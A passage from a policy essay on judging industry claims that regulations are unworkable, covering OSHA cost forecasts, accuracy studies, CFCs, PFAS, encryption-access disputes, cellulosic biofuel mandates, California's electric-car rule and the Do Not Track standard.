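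The change in the limit made little practical difference, because an instrument sensitive to 1 ppm could not have been used to enforce a much lower one. The change in the respirator rules could have mattered more, because a worker trailing a hose along catwalks and ladders can fall, and one had died that way. Nobody knows whether the plants could have run under the original proposal. But the industry's forecast of what it could achieve was wrong by a factor of ten. Heckman also recalled that 10 ppm was the lowest level the industry had said it could live with, and that companies had to "surprise" themselves by going lower.

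### Eight workplace rules

The vinyl chloride case is famous partly for how bad the forecast was, so it is a poor guide to the typical error. The Office of Technology Assessment examined seven other OSHA rules in the same way. OSHA made all the forecasts in the table except the one for vinyl chloride, which came from its consultant.

| Rule and industry studied | Forecast cost | Realised cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
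| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978: textiles | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978: smelters that recycle lead | $150 million of investment | At most about $20 million by early 1994, with most required controls missing |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984: hospitals | $24 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde, 1987: metal foundries | $11 million a year | $6 million a year |
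| Grain dust, 1987: grain elevators and mills | $41–69 million a year | Unknown, but few or no closures |
| Power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year, with larger savings | Almost nobody adopted the technology that the rule allowed |
| Window-cleaning and maintenance platforms, 1989 | A net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

Hospitals spent more than OSHA had forecast partly because many chose to cut exposure well below the legal limit. Their managers worried about the health effects of small doses and about future lawsuits. Some of the extra spending was therefore not a cost of the rule.

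The office also recorded that in six of the eight cases, the industries had argued that compliance would be unworkable because the technology did not exist, companies would close or prices would soar. In five of those six cases, all except lead smelting, the most affected industries complied without great difficulty.

The office warned that its sample was not representative. It had deliberately included many rules that people expected to be costly and industries where compliance looked hardest. It argued that this made its findings more impressive, because even the difficult cases had mostly turned out well.

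That reasoning works for whether companies could comply, but not for the size of the cost errors. Suppose an agency's forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low by chance. The rules with the highest forecasts will include many whose forecasts are too high, and those rules will turn out to cost less than expected. A sample of expensive-looking rules will therefore tend to make forecasters look biased even if they aren't.

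### Agency forecasts and industry forecasts

Broader surveys rely less on a few famous cases, but it matters whose forecasts they test. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, studied only forecasts by government agencies. They counted a forecast as accurate if it fell within 25 percent of the result. Of 28 rules, the agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated it for 3. The researchers could not judge all of the other 11.

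The total can mislead, though. Suppose a town expects to build 20 speed humps at $5,000 each, for a total of $100,000, but builds only 12, at $5,000 each. The town correctly forecast the cost per hump, but it spent $40,000 less than planned because it left eight streets unprotected.

Harrington and colleagues found that much the same often happened with real rules. For OSHA and EPA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit, such as a plant or a tonne of pollution, were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were lower than forecast largely because the rules reduced pollution or exposure by less than the agencies had expected.

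Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's 1999 working paper, *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, covers 25 of the rules in more detail. Eight of them used economic incentives, such as pollution permits that companies could trade. Agencies had overestimated the cost of at least seven of the eight. This makes sense, because such rules let companies look for the cheapest way to comply.

The best summary of the evidence on industry forecasts is *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), in which R. David Simpson, an economist at the EPA, reviewed ten earlier surveys. One, by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett in 1980, tested industry and EPA forecasts of investment under the same five rules. Another, by Hart Hodges in 1997, looked mainly at industry forecasts for 12 rules. In 2005 the White House budget office compared agency forecasts with results for 40 rules.

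| Survey | Whose forecasts | Forecasts that were too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | Industry | 4 of 5 |
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett | EPA | 3 of 5 |
| Hodges | Mainly industry | 12 of 12 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Agencies | 14 of 28 |
| White House budget office | Agencies | 16 of 40 |

Eleven of the 12 forecasts in Hodges's survey were more than double the later figure, but Harrington and colleagues point out that some of those later figures were also forecasts. The budget office's figures are much less one-sided. Agencies' forecasts were too low for 12 of the 40 rules it reviewed and roughly right for another 12.

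When researchers compared industry and agency forecasts, the industry forecasts were usually further off. A survey of 17 EPA rules on fuels and vehicles, which Simpson also summarises, found that both tended to predict larger price rises than consumers saw, but the EPA came closer. It is therefore a mistake to use an industry's record to discredit an agency's estimate, or an agency's error to prove that companies exaggerated.

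The EPA's own later studies show how hard it is to measure realised costs. Its 2014 report covered four case studies and often lacked complete information on what companies had spent (EPA 2014). Kopits, McGartland and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*, write that the four studies examined five rules using the same framework to make comparisons easier. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed research on 13 major EPA rules and found only a few studies that were informative about total cost. They could say more about compliance methods, which differed substantially from what the EPA had expected for nearly 70 percent of the rules.

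Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons of forecasts with results and found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, but only slightly. A regulator who corrects only the cost estimates will make rules look better than they are.

### Simpson's doubts

Simpson accepts that most forecasts turn out too high, but denies that this proves bias. A forecaster can be too high most of the time and still be right on average.

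Suppose an agency forecasts that each of ten rules will cost $100 million. Nine cost $80 million each and one costs $280 million. The agency overestimated the cost of nine rules out of ten, yet the total was $1 billion, as it forecast. Simpson argues that real costs are probably lopsided in this way. Total cost is often the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and occasionally both are unexpectedly large. For example, if two independent quantities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages one quarter but falls below that average about 60 percent of the time.

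Averaging the ratio of forecast cost to actual cost also makes unbiased forecasts look too high. If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best forecast is $100 million. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it. The average of those two ratios is 1.33, which makes the forecast look a third too high.

Simpson then tested for bias using the 18 rules for which he could find comparable figures. He fitted a straight line that predicted realised cost from forecast cost. Unbiased forecasts would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. He found an intercept of −0.09 (standard error 0.13) and a slope of 0.95 (standard error 0.08). Neither differed significantly from its unbiased value.

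This is only weakly reassuring, because with 18 rules the data are compatible with a slope from about 0.77 to 1.13 and don't rule out a substantial tendency to overestimate. Only one of the 18 was an EPA rule, and eight were Dutch. Simpson drew a more useful conclusion, that the forecasts may be inaccurate without being biased. The ratio of forecast to result ranged from about 0.2 to 11, so an agency could be right on average and still be badly wrong about a particular rule.

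His statistical argument also applies to industry forecasts, but it is a weaker defense of them. A lopsided distribution can explain why most forecasts are somewhat high, but not easily why every forecast in a survey was high and nearly all were more than double the actual figure.

### Why forecasts miss

Forecasters usually base their cost estimates on equipment they already know. Analysts of a rule to reduce acid rain expected devices called scrubbers to remove 80–85 percent of the sulphur dioxide from power station smoke, but the scrubbers typically removed about 95 percent. Plants also found that they could blend in far more low-sulphur coal than engineers had assumed. Early industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton. By 1999, a permit to emit a ton cost about $150, according to Harrington and colleagues.

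Sometimes a forecaster leaves out a cheaper method that already exists. OSHA knew that foundries could switch to resins containing less formaldehyde, as most later did, but it based its estimate on ventilation and enclosures. It did so because it needed to convince a court that the rule was feasible, and familiar equipment was the safest basis for that argument. Textile mills complied with the cotton dust rule largely by buying modern machines, which they also needed to compete with foreign producers, so how much of that spending counts as a cost of the rule is a matter of judgement.

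Ordinary adaptation can matter as much as invention. When the US government considered limiting the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, one estimate was that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. After the limit took effect, farmers destroyed only three because they found other ways to deal with the problem.

Companies may also spend less than forecast because they did not comply, so low spending alone does not show that the forecast was wrong. Lead smelters spent a fraction of the forecast because few of them installed the controls OSHA required. They relied on respirators and better hygiene, which helped lower the lead in workers' blood, but in 1994 the lead in the air at most plants still exceeded even the old limit.

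Agencies often soften a rule before adopting it. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of 12 rules, all of which changed during development in ways that saved companies money. They suspect that agencies often fail to update their estimates after late changes, though their evidence was mainly anecdotal. An objector may therefore be right about the proposal but seem wrong when judged against the final rule, as Heckman complained.

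Padding is the hardest cause to measure. Companies that expect to pay for a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and agencies often rely on the companies' data. Companies also complain when an agency's estimate is too low but seldom when it is too high, so agencies are more likely to correct underestimates than overestimates. Estimates can be padded without anyone lying, since an engineer who quotes for a job before designing it will usually add a margin for surprises.

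Delay may also explain part of the gap. If opponents hold up a rule for three years and engineers use the time to find a cheaper method, the original forecast will look exaggerated, even though it might have been right for a rule that took effect immediately. An objector who asks for more time should therefore be able to say how its engineers would use it.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals: when the objector gets a substitute

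Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents. They destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, long opposed controls on CFCs but endorsed an international limit in 1986. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

DuPont's patents on several promising substitutes help explain the change. A phase-out might let the company replace a cheap product that many companies made with a new one that fewer could make. Harrington and colleagues cite this as a possible case of a company gaining from regulation. The scientific evidence was also getting stronger, so DuPont's concern for the ozone layer may still have been sincere.

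The costs of replacing CFCs were also changing. In 1986 nobody had a commercial process for making HFC-134a, which could replace the CFC in car air conditioners, and in its analysis that year the EPA did not expect it to. By 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning were using it. Users of CFC solvents relied less on new compounds and often changed their production processes to use less solvent. The EPA's first analysis generally overestimated the costs, while its 1988 revision was more accurate.

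A company may therefore be right when it says it has no substitute, yet have one two years later. A regulator can ask which substitutes the company is testing, who owns the patents and when production could start. The answers help predict when the company's opposition will weaken. They also help the regulator judge the rule's supporters, since a company that would sell the substitute has a reason to understate the rule's cost.

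### PFAS: one family, many forecasts

The same questions arise over PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals behind the American dispute about drinking water. In January 2023, authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed restricting the whole family, about 10,000 substances, across the European Union. Companies use PFAS in products such as frying pans, rain jackets, medical devices and equipment for making computer chips.

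No single forecast of feasibility can cover all these uses. A company that already sells a PFAS-free jacket has shown that one can be made, but not that a chip factory can replace the PFAS in its seals. The five countries allowed for this by proposing exemptions of 5 or 12 years, after an 18-month transition, for uses where substitutes were not ready. An industry association that says "we cannot replace PFAS" should therefore have to say which use it means, what its members have tried and how long they need. If it also opposes the restriction for uses where its members already sell substitutes, a lack of technology can't be its only reason.

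The history of overestimated costs may not apply to drinking water. Water utilities comply with the American limits by building treatment plants, many of them public. Harrington and colleagues note that governments more often underestimate the costs of public investments, including sewage treatment. The utilities' complaint that the EPA's estimate was too low therefore deserves more initial credit than a similar complaint from a factory owner who could redesign a product.

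### A starting estimate for the next claim

The eight OSHA cases give a rough starting estimate of how likely an industry is to be right when it says a rule is unworkable. Industries made that claim about six of the rules and were wrong about five, if we count lead as a correct prediction. Six cases are too few for a reliable percentage. One cautious method is to add one imaginary correct prediction and one imaginary wrong one, which gives two correct out of eight, or a one in four chance that a new claim is right. For costs, the surveys suggest initially assuming that an industry's estimate is probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more, and that an agency's estimate is more likely to be too high than too low but could be far off in either direction.

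These estimates should change quickly in response to evidence about the particular rule. In 1974, measurements showing that exposure had fallen by two-thirds in a few months weakened the claim that plants had reached their limit. Evidence that every known method had failed in a serious trial would support such a claim. Most of these studies leave out indirect costs, such as investments that companies forgo, so low compliance costs do not prove that a rule was cheap for society.

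A more serious problem is that researchers can study only rules that took effect. Suppose industries call 20 proposed rules impossible and are right about ten of them. If regulators recognise eight of those ten and drop them, 12 rules remain, and the industries were right about only two of them. A researcher would find that one in six warnings was correct, when half of the original 20 were. The one in four estimate may therefore understate how often objectors are right, particularly where regulators are good at recognising valid objections.

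## Recognise technical objections that were right

The record of past forecasts leaves out most warnings that governments heeded. Disputes over access to encrypted messages, a fuel made from plant waste, and electric cars in the 1990s help fill that gap. In each, the objectors' central technical claim has held up, at least for the date the rule set. These cases can show what a sound objection looks like and how early an outsider could have recognised it. They were chosen because the objectors were right, so they can't show how often objectors are right.

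### Access to encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message has no key, so it can't read the message for the police or check it for images of child abuse. Most computer scientists who oppose government access accept the goals of catching criminals and protecting children. They claim that criminals will find ways to avoid any access built for the police, or that building it will make the system less secure against everyone else.

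In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls and data but leave them open to wiretaps. Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the device began each conversation by sending a copy of that conversation's key, encrypted with another key that the government knew. An official with a wiretap could decrypt the copy and use it to decrypt the conversation.

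Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype and found a flaw, which he reported in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip decrypted a message only if the field containing the locked key passed a check, but the check was only 16 bits long, so a random fake passed about once in 65,536 tries. At roughly 0.04 seconds a try, a computer needed about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that passed. The two users could then communicate normally, but the government's copy of the key was useless.

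The US standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the design had met its basic objective and was still the only technology to combine strong security with lawful wiretaps. NIST had a point, since 42 minutes is a long wait before a phone call, though not before an email. The flaw also looked fixable, because a 32-bit check would have raised the average wait to about five years. Blaze had shown that this design could fail at its main purpose and that its designers had missed the problem. He had not proved that government access was impossible. The flaw supported the warning that criminals would evade the system, but not the warning that outsiders would break in.

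The second warning is the subject of *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), by 15 computer security specialists, including Blaze. By then, the US government had long since abandoned its 1990s proposals, as Abelson and colleagues recall. They made three main arguments against new ones:

- Modern services often use a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. Guaranteed access would mean keeping keys, or extra copies of messages, that are safer deleted.
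- Access systems add complexity, and complex systems have more flaws.
- Whoever stores the keys becomes a target, because one theft would expose a great many people.

Attackers have already exploited access meant for the police. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, reportedly reaching systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Neither case involved end-to-end encryption.

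The specialists claimed that nobody had shown how to build an access system without large new risks, not that nobody could build one. Statewatch's *Keys Under Doormats*, a news item on the report, quotes their demand for "a concrete technical proposal" and for answers to a list of questions.

In 2018, two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add the police to a suspect's chat. Critics replied that the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and that the feature could be abused. The proposal shifted the debate to a particular design, but it didn't end the opposition.

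### Scanning "where technically feasible"

Britain's Online Safety Bill let the regulator, Ofcom, order a company to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. For end-to-end encrypted services, most people had in mind client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before it is encrypted.

On 6 September 2023 a minister, Lord Parkinson, told the House of Lords that Ofcom would not use the power until it was "technically feasible", according to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*. He said that if no technology met the standards for accuracy and privacy, Ofcom could not require its use. The digital-rights group EFF called this a notable step back, because he had earlier written that companies had already developed such technology.

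Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023), the official record of the debate, shows why the assurance didn't satisfy everyone. Lord Moylan, a member of the minister's own party, pointed out that the words "technically feasible" were not in the clause. If a company said something was impossible and Ofcom didn't believe the company, Ofcom could still try to enforce the order.

The government had already funded five projects in 2021 to detect abuse images on encrypted services. Academic evaluators reported in 2023 that such tools could not guarantee the confidentiality of users' messages. Apple also announced a client-side scanning system in 2021, but shelved it the next year. Within weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted an early version of the image-matching software from Apple's devices and made harmless images that the software wrongly matched to each other. Apple said the final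 version would differ and a second check would catch such errors.

Accuracy is a separate problem from encryption. Suppose one image in a million is illegal, and a tool flags all of them, but also wrongly flags one in every 10,000 innocent images. In ten million images, it would flag 10 illegal ones and about 1,000 innocent ones.

British accuracy standards for detection tools came into force only in September 2026. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that by mid-November Ofcom had not announced the approval of any tool. Ofcom said it had no power to regulate devices, and it left client-side scanning out of its new safety rules. But it can still order scanning with an approved tool.

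In *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), Ofcom says that when it approves a tool, it will not consider the risks of using it on an encrypted service. It expects to weigh those risks later, when deciding whether to order a particular company to use the tool. Ofcom could therefore approve a tool as accurate before anyone had answered the objection about encryption.

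In June 2026 the British government also announced a plan to have devices scan for nude images. The messaging service Signal called the plan "mass surveillance", according to TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026). By September the government was preparing to legislate for child safety controls on devices, McConvey (2026) reports in *Device-level child safety controls to be legislated in UK as deadline expires*.

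The European Union's position is less settled. The Commission's 2022 proposal covered encrypted messages, but by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded them, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Interim rules also exclude encrypted messages, while allowing companies to scan other messages voluntarily until April 2028.

But Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that, in a leaked document, the Irish presidency of the Council, which represents member states, proposes dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the permanent rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to the campaigner Breyer (2026) in *EU Governments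 to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*. The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December.

France's representative described the provisional exclusion as a concession to the European Parliament, so it doesn't show that governments accept the technical argument. The best evidence that the objectors are right is that after three decades of official interest, no government has produced a design that independent specialists widely accept as safe. That is strong evidence about existing technology, but it can't prove that nobody will ever find such a design.

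### A fuel that nobody was making

Cellulosic biofuel is made from the woody parts of plants, such as straw, corn stalks and wood chips. In 2007 the US Congress wanted to replace some imported oil without using more food crops, so it required refiners and fuel importers to use rising amounts of this fuel, reaching 16 billion gallons in 2022. When Congress set this requirement, no commercial-scale plant in the United States was making the fuel.

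Congress allowed for a shortfall in production by requiring the EPA to forecast each year's production in advance and, if the forecast was below the figure in the law, reduce the requirement to match. Refiners could meet the reduced requirement by buying credits from the government. The table gives volumes in gallons, adjusted to the energy content of ethanol.

| Year | Volume in the 2007 law | Requirement after the EPA's reduction | Qualifying production |
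| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 100 million | 6.5 million | None |
| 2011 | 250 million | 6.6 million | None |
| 2012 | 500 million | 10.45 million | About 20,000 |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 6 million, later cut to 810,185 | About 0.8 million |

The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main trade association, challenged the 2012 requirement in court. It argued that the EPA had to make a realistic forecast and had instead set a hopeful target, an argument that didn't depend on opposing biofuel.

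In *American Petroleum Institute v. EPA* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the refiners. The EPA had said it wanted to encourage the biofuel industry's growth, and the court ruled that the law called for a neutral prediction. Credits for 2012 cost 78 cents a gallon, so refiners as a group could have paid at most about $8 million. That is very little for the oil industry, but they would have been paying for failing to buy fuel that didn't exist.

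The court also explained why this was different from a rule that forces new technology. A vinyl chloride plant could redesign its own reactors, whereas a refiner had little control over whether another company's biofuel plant worked. The court summed up the EPA's message to biofuel producers as "If you fail, we'll fine your customers." Anyone assessing a feasibility claim can ask whether the rule puts pressure on the people who could solve the problem.

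The court rejected API's challenge to the EPA's larger target for all advanced biofuels, because refiners could meet that target with other fuels. API was right about the forecast even though it had called for the repeal of the whole biofuel programme in late 2012.

Money alone had not solved the supply problem. Range Fuels received a $76 million federal grant and an $80 million loan guarantee for a plant in Georgia, but the plant closed in 2011 without reaching commercial production. In a 2009 proposal, the EPA expected a single company, Cello Energy, to supply 70 million of the 100 million gallons due in 2010. Soon afterwards, a jury found that Cello had defrauded an investor.

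Even after the court's ruling, the EPA's first figure for 2013 was about seven times too high. Volumes grew later, mainly because the agency decided in 2014 to count gas from landfills and similar sources. For 2022, the EPA required 630 million gallons, about 4 percent of the volume Congress had written into the law.

### Electric cars in 1998

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, required cars with no exhaust emissions to make up 2 percent of the seven largest carmakers' California sales in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars. General Motors had encouraged the board by showing an electric prototype, the Impact, that January.

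The carmakers said they supported cleaner air but that batteries would not be good enough by 1998. They had some reason to know, because in 1991 the three big American carmakers had formed a battery research consortium with the federal government, with a budget of about $260 million.

The board asked four battery experts to check, and in December 1995 they reported that advanced batteries could not be commercially available before 2000 or 2001, even if development went smoothly. Lead-acid batteries were available, but they stored little energy for their weight. The electric car that General Motors released a year later had a battery that weighed about 530 kilograms, held about 16.5 kilowatt-hours and took the car less than 100 miles. A typical modern pack of the same weight, at around 150 watt-hours per kilogram, would hold about 80 kilowatt-hours.

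In March 1996 the board dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002 but kept the 10 percent requirement for 2003. In return, the carmakers agreed to put up to 3,750 cars with advanced batteries on the road as a demonstration, and to sell cleaner petrol cars nationwide. Batteries were still expensive in 2000, when a second expert panel reviewed them. The board later weakened the 2003 requirement after General Motors, DaimlerChrysler and a group of dealers won a court order against it.

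Lithium-ion batteries eventually solved most of the problem. A pack cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and about $115 in 2024. Fully electric cars passed 10 percent of new car sales in California around 2022, almost two decades after the original deadline.

The carmakers were right about 1998 and probably about 2003, but anyone who concluded that electric cars would never sell was wrong. People still disagree about how hard General Motors tried to market its car and whether buyers would have accepted a short range at a lower price, but the evidence on batteries doesn't depend on either answer.

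Whether an objection means "not yet" or "never" affects what a regulator should do next. California delayed and weakened its mandate but kept it, and carmakers that sold too few clean cars could buy credits from those that sold more. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla earned about $68 million from such credits and reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. If California had abandoned the mandate because the objection to its date was correct, it would have removed a source of income for a company that helped show that the technology worked.

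### Four marks of a sound objection

These cases share four features, to different degrees. The vinyl chloride industry said it couldn't meet a limit and then met it, so a feature that was also present in that case can't by itself identify a sound objection.

| Mark | Encryption | Cellulosic biofuel | Electric cars | Vinyl chloride |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts with no stake agree | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
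| Others can reproduce the failure | Yes for Clipper, partly for scanning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Suppliers can't deliver even when paid | Yes, so far | Yes | Yes, in the 1990s | No |
| The objector says what would end the objection | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

**Experts with no stake agreed with the objection.** Blaze's finding was especially credible because it could hurt his employer, AT&T, which sold a telephone containing the Clipper chip. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the United States was unlikely to reach its 2022 biofuel target without major innovation or a change in policy. California commissioned its own battery panel.

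But this mark was partly present for vinyl chloride too, since the government's consultant wrongly doubted that plants could get close to OSHA's limit. That consultant had relied heavily on the industry's data, and independent experts are most useful when their data are independent too. Their judgment is also more reliable about existing technology, such as a battery on a test bench, than about what engineers will invent under pressure.

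**The objections that were right pointed to failures that others could reproduce.** Anyone with the Clipper prototype could repeat Blaze's test. For biofuel, counting the gallons was enough, and a driver could measure an electric car's range. The vinyl chloride companies could only predict failure, because no plant had yet tried all the available controls.

However, a reproducible failure is evidence only against the design that failed. Clipper's 16-bit check was too short, but another scheme could use a longer one. A regulator should ask whether the failure comes from a detail or from something that every version of the mechanism would share. Every version would share the danger of storing everyone's keys, so that danger is a more serious objection to government access than the flaw Blaze found.

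**Suppliers can't deliver even when paid.** This sign best separates the objections that were right from those that were wrong. Range Fuels had public money, the carmakers' consortium had a large budget, and the British projects had grants, but none produced what the rule required in time. For vinyl chloride, by contrast, a better process was on sale within a year.

If no suitable product is on sale before a rule exists, that is weak evidence for a technical objection. It is stronger evidence if several competing teams with enough money have seriously tried to make one. The five British projects were small, so their failure is weaker evidence than the failure of the battery programme.

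Some objectors made clearer than others what would resolve their objection. API's complaint about the forecast would have lapsed once producers made the forecast volume of fuel. The encryption specialists asked for a concrete design and answers to their questions. The carmakers were less clear. Their 1996 agreement implied that better batteries would satisfy them, yet some later sued over the 2003 requirement. The vinyl chloride industry proposed a looser limit but didn't say what evidence would persuade it to accept the strict one.

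An objector can easily fake a stated condition by choosing one that nobody will ever meet. API, by contrast, gave a precise and reasonable condition for one objection while campaigning against the whole programme. A regulator can use that condition to decide whether to fix the forecast, but not to predict whether API will then support the rule.

### What an observer could have known in time

All four marks were visible before some important decision, but few were visible when lawmakers first set the target.

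The reproducible failure in Clipper appeared in mid-1994, a few months after the government adopted the standard and before many people used it. *Keys Under Doormats* set out the general arguments eight years before British legislators passed the scanning power. In the biofuel case, anyone could see in 2007 that there were no commercial plants. This justified doubt about the first few years, but was weak evidence about 2022. By the time the EPA set the 2012 requirement, it had seen two years without any qualifying production, a failed flagship plant and the National Research Council's report. California had no answer from its experts in 1990, but it had one two years before the 1998 deadline.

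An expert opinion and a stated condition can be obtained while a rule is still a proposal. The other two marks usually appear only after somebody has tried to comply. A legislature that waits for them may wait forever, which is also the risk of accepting any objection that it is "too early" to regulate. But if it ignores them, it may fine people for not buying a fuel that doesn't exist.

One solution is to set both the target and a date, well before the deadline, for an independent review of whether suppliers can deliver. California reviewed its mandate every two years, so the battery panel reported in time. The biofuel law required a new forecast every year, which worked badly only because the EPA let its hopes influence the number. The British scanning power has a weaker safeguard, because the minister's promise about feasibility is not in the clause and accreditation doesn't examine the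 main technical objection.

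## Examine the alternative the objector offers: privacy

An objector who shares a rule's goal should be able to name another way to reach it. The resident who opposed speed humps asked for a speed camera. A neighbour might instead suggest that local drivers sign a pledge to slow down. Five questions help to compare these alternatives.

| Question | Speed camera | Drivers' pledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
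| Would it reach the goal? | Probably, if cameras have slowed traffic on similar streets | Only among drivers who sign it and keep their word |
| Who enforces it? | The police, with fines | Nobody |
| By when? | As soon as the town can install one | No date |
| Who carries the burden? | Speeding drivers, and taxpayers who buy the camera | Parents, who still have to watch the road |
| Does it block stronger rules? | No, the town can add humps later | Yes, if the neighbour wants the town to give up the humps in return |

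Online privacy is a good test case for these questions because companies have offered two alternatives to the rules they opposed, and both have a long record. One is a voluntary signal, and the other is a single national law.

### Do Not Track

When someone opens a news site, the page usually also loads material from advertising companies. Each company can store a cookie, a small file containing a unique number, in the reader's browser and use it to recognise that browser on other sites. This lets a company the reader has never heard of build a record of what she reads.

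In 2007 ten consumer groups asked for a national Do Not Track list, like the Do Not Call list for telemarketing. Browser makers built a setting instead. When a user turned it on, the browser added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent. The final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), defines 1 as a preference not to be tracked and 0 as a preference to allow it. It does not specify what a company must do on receiving a 1, so a company could read the signal and ignore it.

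Advertisers promised to honour it. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade groups that includes Rothenberg's, said it would start work at once and expected to finish within nine months. Its lawyer said about 90 percent of businesses were in its programme, according to Next TV's *Industry Commits to Enforceable Browser-Based Do Not Track*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could pursue any company that broke its promise.

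It also had conditions, which the DAA's managing director later repeated to a Senate committee (Mastria, 2013, *A Status Update on the Development of Voluntary Do-Not-Track Standards*). Companies would honour a signal only if the user had chosen it and had first read an explanation of its effect, including that some data collection might continue. They could still collect browsing data for purposes such as fraud prevention, market research and product development.

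### The dispute over defaults

Microsoft's plan to turn the signal on by default, which Rothenberg opposed, came three months after the promise. In June 2012, the Do Not Track working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, agreed that browsers should not send the signal by default, but Microsoft went ahead anyway.

The advertisers had a good argument. A signal that a company switches on for everybody is little evidence of what any one user wants, and the promise had excluded such signals from the start. Antivirus programs and Wi-Fi routers, as well as browsers, could add the line "DNT: 1", so a company that received it had no reliable way to tell whether a person had chosen it.

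But Mastria also complained about Mozilla's Firefox, where users had to tick a box themselves. He objected that Mozilla didn't tell them some data collection might continue. Mozilla could have fixed that by adding one sentence beside the box.

### The dispute over "tracking"

The working group also had to decide what companies would stop doing. Schunter and Swire (2013) set out the rival definitions in *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision*. As the group's co-chairs, they were defending their own ruling, but they quote the industry's representatives at length.

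The group's June 2013 draft defined tracking as keeping or using, after a page had loaded, any records that could be linked to a particular user or device. It then listed permitted uses. The DAA proposed a narrower definition that covered only the sites or addresses a user had visited. Under it, a company that had deleted the addresses could keep conclusions drawn from them. Shane Wiley of Yahoo gave the example of a cookie numbered 1234 with an interest score of 4 for off-road vehicles and 14 for buying flowers. The company could keep using those scores to choose advertisements for a person who had turned on Do Not Track. To stop the targeted advertisements, that person would have had to find and use the industry's separate opt-out tool.

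This was much less than the DAA had offered in 2012. Mike Zaneis, the Interactive Advertising Bureau's general counsel, told the group that the industry had once been willing to treat the signal as an opt-out. He said that position was "no longer tenable" because 20 to 25 percent of his members' users were now sending the signal, and he expected the figure to approach 50 percent. By comparison, fewer than 2 million Americans, under 1 percent of the population, had used the industry's own opt-out tool by April 2013.

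The advertisers may have withdrawn because software was sending so many of the signals without anyone choosing to, or because they could accept an opt-out only as long as hardly anyone used it. Both reasons probably played a part. In the DAA's favour, it took part until May 2013 in talks on keeping the signal off by default, and many in the group doubted that any technical fix would work. But after that it stopped trying to fix the defaults and proposed to weaken the signal for everyone, including people who had deliberately turned it on.

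The co-chairs rejected the proposal in July, finding it "less protective of privacy and user choice" than the industry's earlier initiatives, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie (2013). The DAA left in September, complaining that after two years the group still hadn't agreed on a definition of tracking or of the harm it wanted to prevent. The complaint was fair, since Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who wanted stricter rules, had already resigned because he saw no path to consensus, and Swire (2013) wrote that he no longer saw one either.

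The DAA promised to immediately start its own process on browser signals. The next year it asked the W3C to drop its standard, Associations Now (2014) reports.

Later events offer a rough test of the complaint about defaults. Microsoft stopped sending the signal by default in 2015, and the final specification told ordinary browsers to leave it off until the user chose it. Although this gave the advertisers the default they wanted, the W3C closed the group in January 2019, saying that "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia 2019). The advertisers had lost the argument over definitions, since the final text still covered data derived from a person's browsing. So the default was a real problem, but probably not the main obstacle.

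### The industry's own opt-out

Mastria testified while the committee's chairman was promoting a Do Not Track bill. He offered the DAA's existing tool as an alternative to the bill, telling the senators that the tool already met the bill's goals and that self-regulation was more flexible than legislation.

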